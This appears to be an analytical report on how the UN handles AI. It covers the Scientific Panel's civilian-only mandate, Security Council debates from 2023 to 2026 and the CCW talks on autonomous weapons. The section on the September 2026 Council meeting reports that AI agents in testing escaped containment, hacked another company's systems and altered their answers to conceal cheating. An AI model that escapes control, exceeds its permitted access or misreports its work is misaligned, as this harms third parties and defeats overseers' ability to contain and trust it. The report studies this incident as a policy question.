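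Guterres still raised security, warning that AI can "tilt the balance of security" and that people are deploying it faster than anyone can keep up, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. That remark would be hard to explain fully without mentioning armies. He can make it because the Secretary-General has a wider mandate than the Panel, whose members would have to limit their explanation to civilian uses.

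### A Russian draft divides the Second Committee

In late November 2026 Russia brought a draft resolution on the two bodies, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reported that the text supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that one of the draft's 13 paragraphs calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and that the drafters left out military uses.

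The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) sets out the positions recorded in the UN's press release on the meeting, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, apparently the review of the Compact, before states had begun to discuss the substance. The United Kingdom noted that the draft did not have consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly to the procedure.

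Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Mexico voted in favour, unlike the Europeans, but had a similar concern and asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different account to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Its article *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) presented the vote as a victory over Western opposition.

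The governments disagreed about technology, procedure, money and who should lead, but none of the reported objections concerned the exclusion of military AI. The clause had now appeared in an American resolution, then a Chinese one, a global compact, a resolution that Spain and Costa Rica steered, and finally a Russian draft that the United States voted against. This is good evidence for path dependence, but it is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that all of these sponsors or their allies have armed forces they would like to keep out of the discussion. The exclusion was also natural in this case because the draft was in the Second Committee, and weapons go to the First Committee. The plenary was due to vote on the draft in December.

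### The case for the limit and the case against it

Supporters of excluding military AI can point out that the General Assembly adopted resolutions 78/265, 78/311 and 79/325 without a vote. States that guard their military secrets closely accepted a panel of independent scientists, but probably not all of them would have accepted one that could examine their targeting systems. The Panel may also benefit from staying out of disputes over military AI. Ukraine's objection to a single Russian-nominated member shows how quickly the war affected even a civilian body, and a chapter on battlefield AI would have made such disputes much worse. Much of the evidence is also classified, so a panel that can only synthesise existing research would have had little to work with.

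The 2026 votes weaken the first of these arguments but do not refute it. Even with the limit, the United States opposed the Panel and the Russian draft did not win consensus. The limit may have been necessary for agreement in 2025, but it was not sufficient a year later. Nobody can test whether the Panel would have failed without it, because negotiators never had to withdraw a published draft of the resolution that expressly included military AI.

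The second argument is that another body would duplicate the work of the UN's existing disarmament bodies. This is a reasonable objection to using the Dialogue as another place to negotiate on weapons, but a much weaker objection to the Panel, because the disarmament side of the UN has no standing scientific panel on AI. The Geneva exchanges on military AI let states share their views, and the CCW's experts represent governments. The split between civilian and military forums has therefore left military AI without the independent scientists that civilian AI has.

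Campaigners objected to the limit even in its mildest form. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025), the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital warned that the opening paragraph of the second revision could exclude many dual-use systems that affect human rights. A facial recognition system that an army and a police force both use would be an example. Part of the worry is that a government could avoid scrutiny of such a system by describing it as military, because nobody in the process has the job of challenging that description. One week later, the third revision made the limit stricter.

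A modest fix would leave the Dialogue as it is but let the Panel assess general-purpose models regardless of who uses them, including published research on military use. States could agree to this when they review the Compact in 2027, since the Assembly wrote the clause and can rewrite it. Governments that want a wider mandate would first have to say so on the record, and none did in the statements reported from the February and November 2026 meetings.

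## Can the Security Council act on AI risk?

The Security Council can consider military matters, which the UN's AI panel and dialogue cannot. The UN Charter gives it "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and does not limit that responsibility to particular technologies, so its fifteen members may take up targeting software, AI-assisted cyberattacks or a model that its developer can no longer control. Its decisions can also bind every UN member. But since the Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, its meetings have produced speeches and statements but no binding measures, and several members have argued that the work belongs elsewhere.

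### How the Charter divides the work

The General Assembly can consider a wider range of issues than the Security Council, but its powers are weaker. Article 10 of the Charter lets it discuss any matter within the Charter and make recommendations, and Articles 11, 13 and 14 mention disarmament, the development of international law and the peaceful settlement of dangerous situations. But the Assembly must refer to the Council any question of peace and security that requires "action", and under Article 12 it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks it to.

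A Security Council debate on AI would not legally prevent the General Assembly from continuing its own work on the subject. A strict reading of Article 12 of the UN Charter could force the Assembly to stop passing resolutions on military AI during such a debate, but the International Court of Justice has interpreted the Charter's limits on the Assembly narrowly. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), it held that "action" in Article 11 means enforcement, and that the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, it accepted the growing practice of the two bodies dealing with the same matter in parallel. A government that opposes a Council meeting on AI because it would pre-empt the Assembly is therefore pointing to a political risk rather than a legal one.

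The Council can discuss a situation, investigate it and recommend a settlement without much formality. To impose enforcement measures, it must first make an Article 39 finding, normally that there is a threat to the peace. This finding lets the Council use its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter. It can order embargoes, asset freezes and other measures short of force under Article 41, and authorise military action under Article 42. Members must carry out its decisions. The Council has used Chapter VII to create criminal tribunals and to make all states pass particular laws, so after a finding on AI it could in theory require states to license the most powerful models.

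The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In the *Tadić* case (1995), a defendant argued that the Council had no power to create the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The tribunal's appeals chamber held that deciding whether a threat exists is largely a political judgment, although it must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. At a Council summit in January 1992, heads of state and government declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had become a threat to peace and security. They added that UN members should address such problems through "the appropriate bodies". The statement can therefore be cited both for and against Council action on AI.

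The voting rules explain much of what has followed. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A procedural decision, such as whether to hold a meeting, also needs nine votes but cannot be vetoed. The presidency rotates monthly, and presidents often choose a subject for a high-level event. An interested government can therefore put AI on the agenda as long as it can find nine votes if anyone objects, but any permanent member can veto a substantive decision about it.

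### Three debates, 2023 to 2025

The United Kingdom used its presidency to convene the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Secretary-General António Guterres feared that AI could bring a defining moment for hate speech and disinformation, and he supported a new UN body for AI modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The members also heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, but it has not created one.

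China compared AI that escapes control to a "runaway horse", while the United States worried that governments would use the technology for censorship and repression, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all, because specialised bodies had already begun an expert discussion that could take years. Brazil, then an elected member, accepted that AI affected security but did not want the Council to treat the whole subject as a security matter. It thought the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was better suited to a long discussion. Because Brazil had no veto, its objection is harder to dismiss as a way of blocking rules.

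The United States brought AI to the Council on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. Guterres warned about recent wars being used as testing grounds for military AI and about any link between AI and nuclear weapons. The British representative, Kariuki, praised American leadership on AI governance in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed "discriminatory barriers", meaning American restrictions on technology, and objected to a small number of countries deciding how the world governs AI, in remarks reported by Zhang (2024) in *China's envoy*. Russia criticised Western dominance of the field, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Neither this meeting nor the one in 2023 produced a resolution or an agreed statement.

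Members also hosted Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and take place outside the Council's official proceedings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on hate speech and false information, and Greece, France and South Korea held another in April 2025 (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

South Korea then made AI the main event of its presidency, with a three-hour open debate on 24 September 2025. In its concept paper, it asked how the Council could address the risks "through its tools and mandates". Bengio, who was not yet co-chair of the Scientific Panel, warned that a few companies or countries could gain a decisive economic or military advantage, that criminals and terrorists could use AI to develop weapons or attack computer systems, and that people could lose control of the most advanced systems. According to the United Nations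 transcript, he asked members to plan for such possibilities "even if their probability is small", and called for technology to verify agreements between countries that do not trust one another.

Poland's president wanted the Council to lead the writing of rules for AI in armed conflict. The Greek prime minister urged it to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. The United States, under a new administration, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, and its representative said that ideological fixations, including "so-called 'existential risks'", endanger progress. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* reports all three positions.

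Russia took almost the reverse of the American view. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that a race to outpace rivals in AI could create existential risks, as the arms race had, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. But Russia did not conclude that the Council should act. Security Council Report's preview of the debate, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), noted Russia's concern about pre-empting the Assembly's working group on cyber security and the GGE in Geneva. Several other members also preferred the Assembly and specialised forums, to avoid duplication. A government's concern about AI risk is evidently a poor guide to whether it wants the Council involved.

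The debate produced no agreed text. On 31 December 2025, four of the Council's fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. It recognised both the benefits of AI for peace and the risks of its irresponsible use. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed the statement. Slovenia's two-year term ended the day it was issued.

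### Frontier AI comes to the Council

The Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026. France held the presidency, and its foreign minister chaired. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The four speakers France invited were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue.

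France needed an argument for bringing a largely commercial technology to the Security Council, which deals with war. In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), de Mooij explains that France relied on dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. AI makes such expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council has long treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace, so it need only accept that AI could put them within reach of more people. It does not have to decide whether AI is itself a threat to the peace.

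That reasoning suits misuse better than loss of control. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen, the Council faces a familiar kind of threat, a person who intends harm. When a company's agents break into another firm's computers without anyone telling them to, nobody has used AI to acquire forbidden expertise. France could reply that the agents' hacking skills are the same dual-use capability whether or not anyone directs them. The Council would still have to decide what to order, and who must comply, when no one intended the harm.

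Bengio spoke mainly about loss of control. He told ambassadors that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He described these as actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going, and called for licensing of frontier AI, the most advanced models.

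Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports more specific requests from the three executives. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Delangue wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against fear-based accounts of AI and saw the greatest danger in an imbalance between those who have powerful AI and those who don't.

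Most of these are jobs for a technical agency with engineers, testing procedures and an incident desk staffed day and night. The Council could order states to cooperate with such an agency, but it could not do the work itself. Altman's main political point to members was that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

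The governments then divided, though not simply for and against the Council:

- France wanted AI capabilities to advance no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control them. Its minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global governance mechanism, as Xinhua reported. The British foreign secretary called for transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents.

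- The United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He argued that rapid progress was no reason to press pause, and that dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not "drift toward global governance". His objection applied equally to the Council, the Assembly and any new agency, so moving the subject to a different forum would not answer it.

- China asked for the UN to be the main channel of AI governance, with more influence for developing countries. Fu called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, firm action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI, and restraint in military uses, with humans always keeping the final decision. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China had initiated and which he described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Xinhua's report of his speech contains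 support for the UN as a whole but no request for the Council to make rules.

- Russia came closest to denying the Council's role. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, did not oppose talks on AI, even on its military uses, but insisted that they be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. States should decide for themselves, at the national level, how to keep AI under human control.

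Repkin gave two reasons for keeping the subject out of the Council, according to RAPSI. First, he argued that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats, so Western members could impose a self-interested approach on everyone else. He said those members were already holding summits on military AI without inviting most developing countries. His second reason was expertise. He wanted AI-assisted cyberattacks to go to the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, and military uses to go to the GGE, whose September report he cited as proof that the group worked.

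The complaint that the Council is unrepresentative is fair, since it has no permanent member from Africa or Latin America. The complaint is less convincing as a reason to fear what the Council might do on AI, because Western states held six of the fifteen seats in 2026 and Russia can veto any decision they propose. Russia has also objected in other forums. In December 2025 it opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly, the most representative forum of all. In November 2026 it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the GGE, which has a narrower membership than the Assembly.

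The two forums he named also aren't responsible for a civilian company that loses control of its own model, unless the result is a cyberattack or a weapon. The UN's new Dialogue could discuss such a case but could not make binding decisions. If Gehring and Faude's theory held here, the governments that want the Council to stay out would point to another body with powers as strong as the Council's, but Russia did not.

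Accounts of the meeting record no resolution or agreed statement. De Mooij noted that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents at about the same time, outside the Council. The two governments with the most advanced AI reached that deal by negotiating directly. This is closer to Drezner's expectations than to any account in which the Council decides the outcome.

### What the Council would need

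*Aware but Unwired*, which the Center on International Cooperation published two weeks before the September meeting, identifies five gaps in the Council's readiness for AI. Members have no regular access to technical expertise. They do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries. Existing mechanisms have difficulty establishing who is responsible for harm involving AI. It remains unclear how Article 39 applies to AI. The Council also lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as early warning and sanctions monitoring.

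The Council's gap in expertise showed in the September meeting, where France chose the speakers and three of the four ran companies with an interest in the result. A standing link to the Scientific Panel would clearly help, but it would give the Council only part of the expertise it needs, because the Panel is not allowed to work on military AI. Country discussions also matter, because the Council does most of its practical business there, such as renewing peacekeeping missions and sanctions for specific conflicts. A general debate about AI in New York has little effect on what a UN mission records about drone strikes in Sudan.

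The Center on International Cooperation prefers adapting the Council's existing tools to creating an AI committee, because the permanent members are too divided to create one. It suggests regular briefings, better use of the experts who monitor violations, and a clearer view of when AI contributes to a threat to the peace. The Council had already taken a small step in this direction on 2 September 2026, when it held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

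This advice is perhaps too hopeful about expert panels, though its view of committees is realistic. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for about fifteen years. Briefings are easier to arrange because no permanent member can veto one, although the Council president needs nine votes if another member objects. The Secretary-General can also add AI to country reports. The Council can't name a culprit or settle what Article 39 covers without its permanent members, who now disagree about AI.

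### Four earlier attempts to widen the remit

The Council has several times taken up dangers that its founders would not have considered matters of war and peace. Three of the best-known attempts succeeded and one failed.

| Text | Link to peace and security | What the Council asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1308 (July 2000) | HIV/AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security" | Prevention training, and voluntary testing and counselling, for peacekeepers | Unanimous |
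| Resolution 1540 (April 2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to peace | Laws in every state to keep these weapons from non-state actors | Unanimous, under Chapter VII |
| Resolution 2177 (September 2014) | The Ebola outbreak in Africa is a threat to peace | Aid, and an end to general travel and border restrictions | Unanimous |
| Draft on climate and security (December 2021) | Climate change can worsen conflicts | Attention to climate risks across the UN's work on preventing conflict | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention; Russia's vote was a veto |

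Broad support does not explain why the Security Council adopted the Ebola and AIDS resolutions but not the climate draft. More than 130 states co-sponsored the Ebola resolution, and 113 supported the climate draft. The existence of a more specialised forum does not explain it either. Russia and India opposed the climate draft partly because they considered the UN's climate convention the right place for the subject. But Russia voted for both health resolutions, even though the WHO was already dealing with Ebola and a joint UN programme was already dealing with AIDS.

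The scope of the Council's proposed role mattered more. On AIDS, the Council mainly asked for action concerning its own peacekeepers, and it acknowledged the Assembly's part in dealing with the disease. On Ebola, it addressed one outbreak in three West African countries whose governments wanted help, and the Assembly backed a UN emergency mission the next day. The climate draft would have applied to conflicts everywhere, indefinitely. It asked for little more than reports and analysis at first, but its opponents saw it as the beginning of a permanent role for the Council.

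Resolution 1540 is the exception, because it was general, permanent and binding. India and other states complained that the Council was legislating for the whole world, a power the Charter does not clearly give it. The resolution passed because the five permanent members had settled the text among themselves over several months before showing it to the elected members. China had a reference to intercepting shipments removed. The resolution also contains a clause protecting the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most importantly, the main targets were terrorists and traffickers. The five kept their own nuclear weapons and accepted few duties they were not already carrying out.

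Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and timing may account for part of the pattern. All three successes came before relations among the permanent members were as bad as they are now. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to adopt a resolution on the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly because China and the United States could not agree whether to mention the WHO. Still, in every successful case the permanent members could vote in favour without accepting a significant limit on themselves.

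The Ebola precedent removes one legal obstacle to a finding on loss of control, because it shows that the Council can identify a threat to the peace where there is no aggressor. The political obstacle is harder to remove. The Council could ask for help against Ebola without restraining any powerful state, but measures to prevent loss of control would have to apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, and either government could veto the measures.

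Misuse by terrorists is a more promising subject, because it resembles the case of 2004. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would not restrict any government that already respects the Biological Weapons Convention, and China has also called for action against terrorist misuse. The Council may not need a new mandate, because Resolution 1540 already obliges states to stop non-state actors from making these weapons, whatever tools they use, and to control related technology, including items on national control lists. A government that put certain AI models on its list could treat controlling them as part of that duty.

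The committee that oversees the resolution could encourage other governments to do the same, and its mandate runs until November 2032. When the committee briefed the Council in March 2026, China's envoy still described non-proliferation as a global challenge, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). However, the committee works by consensus, so any Council member could block this recommendation. The committee also cannot punish a government that leaves AI models off its list.

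## Why are autonomous weapons negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons?

In September 2026, Russia told the Security Council that military uses of AI belonged in the CCW's expert group, the GGE, where other states cannot outvote Russia. But the forum also has supporters who badly want a treaty. Governments chose it in 2013, when autonomous weapons had only just reached the UN, moving the subject there from a human rights body.

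### From human rights to the laws of war

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, did the most to put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. In a report to the Human Rights Council in May 2013, he called on every state to suspend the testing, production and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until governments had agreed on a framework. Heyns questioned whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. He treated this as a matter of the right to life, which binds police forces as well as armies.

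Some governments thought a human rights body was the wrong place to discuss weapons. That November the CCW's parties, chaired by the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, agreed to hold informal expert talks the following spring. The convention suited the subject because it restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and its parties can add a protocol for each new kind of weapon. In 1995 they had banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them in battle, and campaigners hoped to repeat that success. The concern about indiscriminate attacks also applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

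The move also changed how decisions were made. The Human Rights Council's 47 members can adopt a resolution by majority vote, while the CCW's parties work by consensus. Governments that wanted no new rules therefore had a good reason to prefer the CCW. Governments that wanted rules China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States would accept also had a good reason to prefer it, since all five were already parties. Campaigners welcomed the 2013 decision too, so it was not simply a manoeuvre by the major powers.

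As with plant patents, the choice of forum affected who attended. Disarmament ambassadors and military lawyers dominate the CCW's meetings, and they discuss autonomous weapons mainly as a problem of distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Relatively few governments participate heavily. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted 49 countries that spoke at the GGE's March 2026 session, either for themselves or for a group. Only Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil spoke ten times or more.

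The CCW's scope clause excludes policing. The convention originally applied to wars between states, and in 2001 its parties extended it to civil wars but expressly left out riots and other internal disturbances. An instrument on autonomous weapons could inherit that limit. The *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the GGE on LAWS worked on, begins its definition of these weapons with "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets to show that the wording was not yet agreed.

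More than sixty UN members are not parties to the CCW. Egypt signed it but never ratified it, and Armenia and Azerbaijan sent only observers to the parties' meeting in November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Azerbaijan heavily used loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, in its 2020 war with Armenia. Neither country would have a vote on a CCW protocol, and neither would be bound by one unless it joined.

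### How single phrases set the limits

The parties first gave experts a mandate only "to discuss the questions" that emerging technologies for lethal autonomous weapons raise, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They have since changed the mandate's verb several times, and each change has altered what the experts could produce.

| Decided | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
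| 2013 | Discuss the questions | Reports from three informal meetings, 2014–2016 |
| 2016 | Explore and agree on possible recommendations, in a new GGE | Eleven guiding principles, completed in 2019 |
| 2019 | Clarify, consider and develop aspects of the "normative and operational framework" | No agreed recommendations on substance by the end of 2021 |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures | Short consensus reports |
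| 2023 | Formulate a set of elements of an instrument | A set of elements, agreed in September 2026 |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Due by the end of 2028 |

Two phrases from 2013 were still in the mandate ten years later. The first required the experts to work "in the context of" the convention's objectives and purpose, which tied them to the laws of war and made it hard to discuss policing. The second limited their subject to "emerging technologies". This lets a government with automated air defences argue that weapons already in service are outside the discussion, although the group could have chosen to examine them.

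The 2023 mandate came closer to lawmaking than any before it, but it did not commit governments to a treaty. It asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so a government could help write the text without accepting that it would become law. This probably explains why Russia, India and the United States were willing to work through a detailed draft. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, told diplomats in New York that the mandate was "a carefully crafted formula" (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

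In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft text from the CCW's expert group a sufficient basis for negotiations. The group had no authority to start negotiations, so 44 states made the request in a working paper to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties that November. The regional groups had trouble finding anyone to chair that meeting. Uganda's ambassador took the post on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three and deal only with administrative decisions. It lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

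By the final session, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said they would negotiate on the basis of the draft. But Automated Decision Research points out that these states were endorsing versions under discussion up to 31 August 2026, and the text changed the following week.

Delegates described the changes days later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Brazil said the final text no longer required autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable. The group had also weakened the wording on prohibitions, including the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations.

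The states did agree on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". They also agreed that complying with the laws of war requires control and human judgment, and on measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. These are real gains because Russia and the United States accepted them too. But the agreement also depended partly on ambiguity. France thought the report confirmed a division between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate, while Cuba thought it did not.

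The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

### A second track in New York

Austria and other governments had meanwhile also taken the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly has adopted three resolutions on it, all of which started in its First Committee.

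| Resolution | For – against – abstaining | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (December 2023) | 152 – 4 – 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 79/62 (December 2024) | 166 – 3 – 15 | Two days of open consultations in New York in May 2025 |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | 164 – 6 – 7 | A call for the CCW's parties to finish the elements |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two under President Biden and opposed the third under President Trump. In October 2026 the First Committee approved another text, which Stop Killer Robots reported under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee's 2025 vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

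The main objection to this track has been that it duplicates the CCW. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. India, which had voted against the first resolution, warned against parallel mandates and rules, and South Korea feared that separate efforts would undermine each other. The objection did not come only from governments trying to avoid a treaty. South Africa wanted the CCW to start negotiations, but it also cautioned against moving the discussions out of the convention because it thought separate forums would deepen the divisions.

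Supporters of the Assembly track can reply that much of its subject is beyond the CCW's reach. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the sponsors of the 2025 resolution listed the danger of an arms race, a lower threshold for starting conflicts and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. The sponsors also wanted ethical and security questions considered alongside legal ones. None of this duplicates a discussion about how the laws of war apply to a weapon. The Assembly has never started a second negotiation on targeting rules, which would duplicate that discussion.

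The sponsors have become more cautious. In 2024 they secured consultations in New York that were open to every state. A year later they arranged no meeting, only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", and asked the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots called this a modest approach that tried to show support for the GGE. The GGE was entering its last year, and the sponsors may have wanted to avoid giving its more reluctant members an excuse to stop cooperating. If so, the complaint about duplication limited the second track even though the sponsors had the votes to expand it.

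Russia's conduct fits Drezner's argument closely. It told other states to leave the matter to the CCW, then told the CCW that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions". The evidence for Helfer's more hopeful account is weaker. Less powerful states have won broad support in a friendlier forum, but by the end of 2026 the resolutions adopted there had not led to a negotiating mandate in Geneva.

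To put pressure on states, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in July 2023 that they conclude a binding instrument by 2026. He repeated the call that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, reports that several delegates cited the deadline two years later at a meeting with the GGE's chair in New York. The deadline roughly matched the GGE's timetable. The parties had asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, which would have left a year for negotiations, but the group needed all three years of its mandate. On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal and called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations. But a Secretary-General cannot order states to negotiate, and after November 2026 no treaty could be concluded by his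 deadline.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and it is their main opportunity to add protocols or set new tasks. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Peru's ambassador was due to chair the committee on new protocols and autonomous weapons.

The most ambitious proposal, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, was to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. European states were divided over that timetable. Belgium, France and Germany had joined Singapore in a working paper that set out a range of options, from extending the old mandate to using a little-known procedure in the convention.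 France said in September that it could support a negotiating mandate but would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Switzerland still wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments.

Peru took a middle position. It wanted the GGE to turn the agreed elements into more specific provisions and decide which systems to prohibit and which to regulate. It also wanted a mandate balanced enough to win broad support, and argued that disagreement about the instrument's legal nature was a reason to keep talking.

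In September the United States delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. States would also voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons. The American statement is consistent with either a serious plan to write a detailed text or an attempt to postpone a decision. At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist.

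Russia also wanted a new mandate, but not one that would lead to new law. It argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that governments should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

Before delegates could discuss any of this, they had to adopt an agenda. The EU is not a party to the CCW but attends as an observer, and observer organisations have long been allowed to speak. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (2026) cited diplomatic sources who predicted on the eve of the conference that Russia would object to this practice and could delay the talks by a day or more. Russia did object on the Monday, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the opening.

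The dispute was never resolved. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure. The parties met informally all week, which in Rauf's view deprived the conference of its mandate to review the convention. He added that many delegations find the EU disruptive because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza. The complaint may have been sincere, but Russia had also held up the GGE's agenda in March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine, and the group had to begin that session informally.

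Under a consensus rule, a state can stop a discussion before it starts by disputing who may speak, without having to oppose the proposal itself. A reluctant government risks little by doing this, because a dispute over speaking rights attracts less criticism than a vote against a ban on autonomous weapons. Informal meetings also make it harder for outsiders to find out later who objected to what.

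Campaigners counted 98 states as favouring a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, and the UN's leaders backed those states. Guterres urged delegates to negotiate "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for binding rules shortly before the conference opened. The talks ended early on Saturday morning with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument rather than negotiate one. According to Rauf, Russia had also insisted on dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". At the end of the mandate, the GGE will recommend what legal form the text should take.

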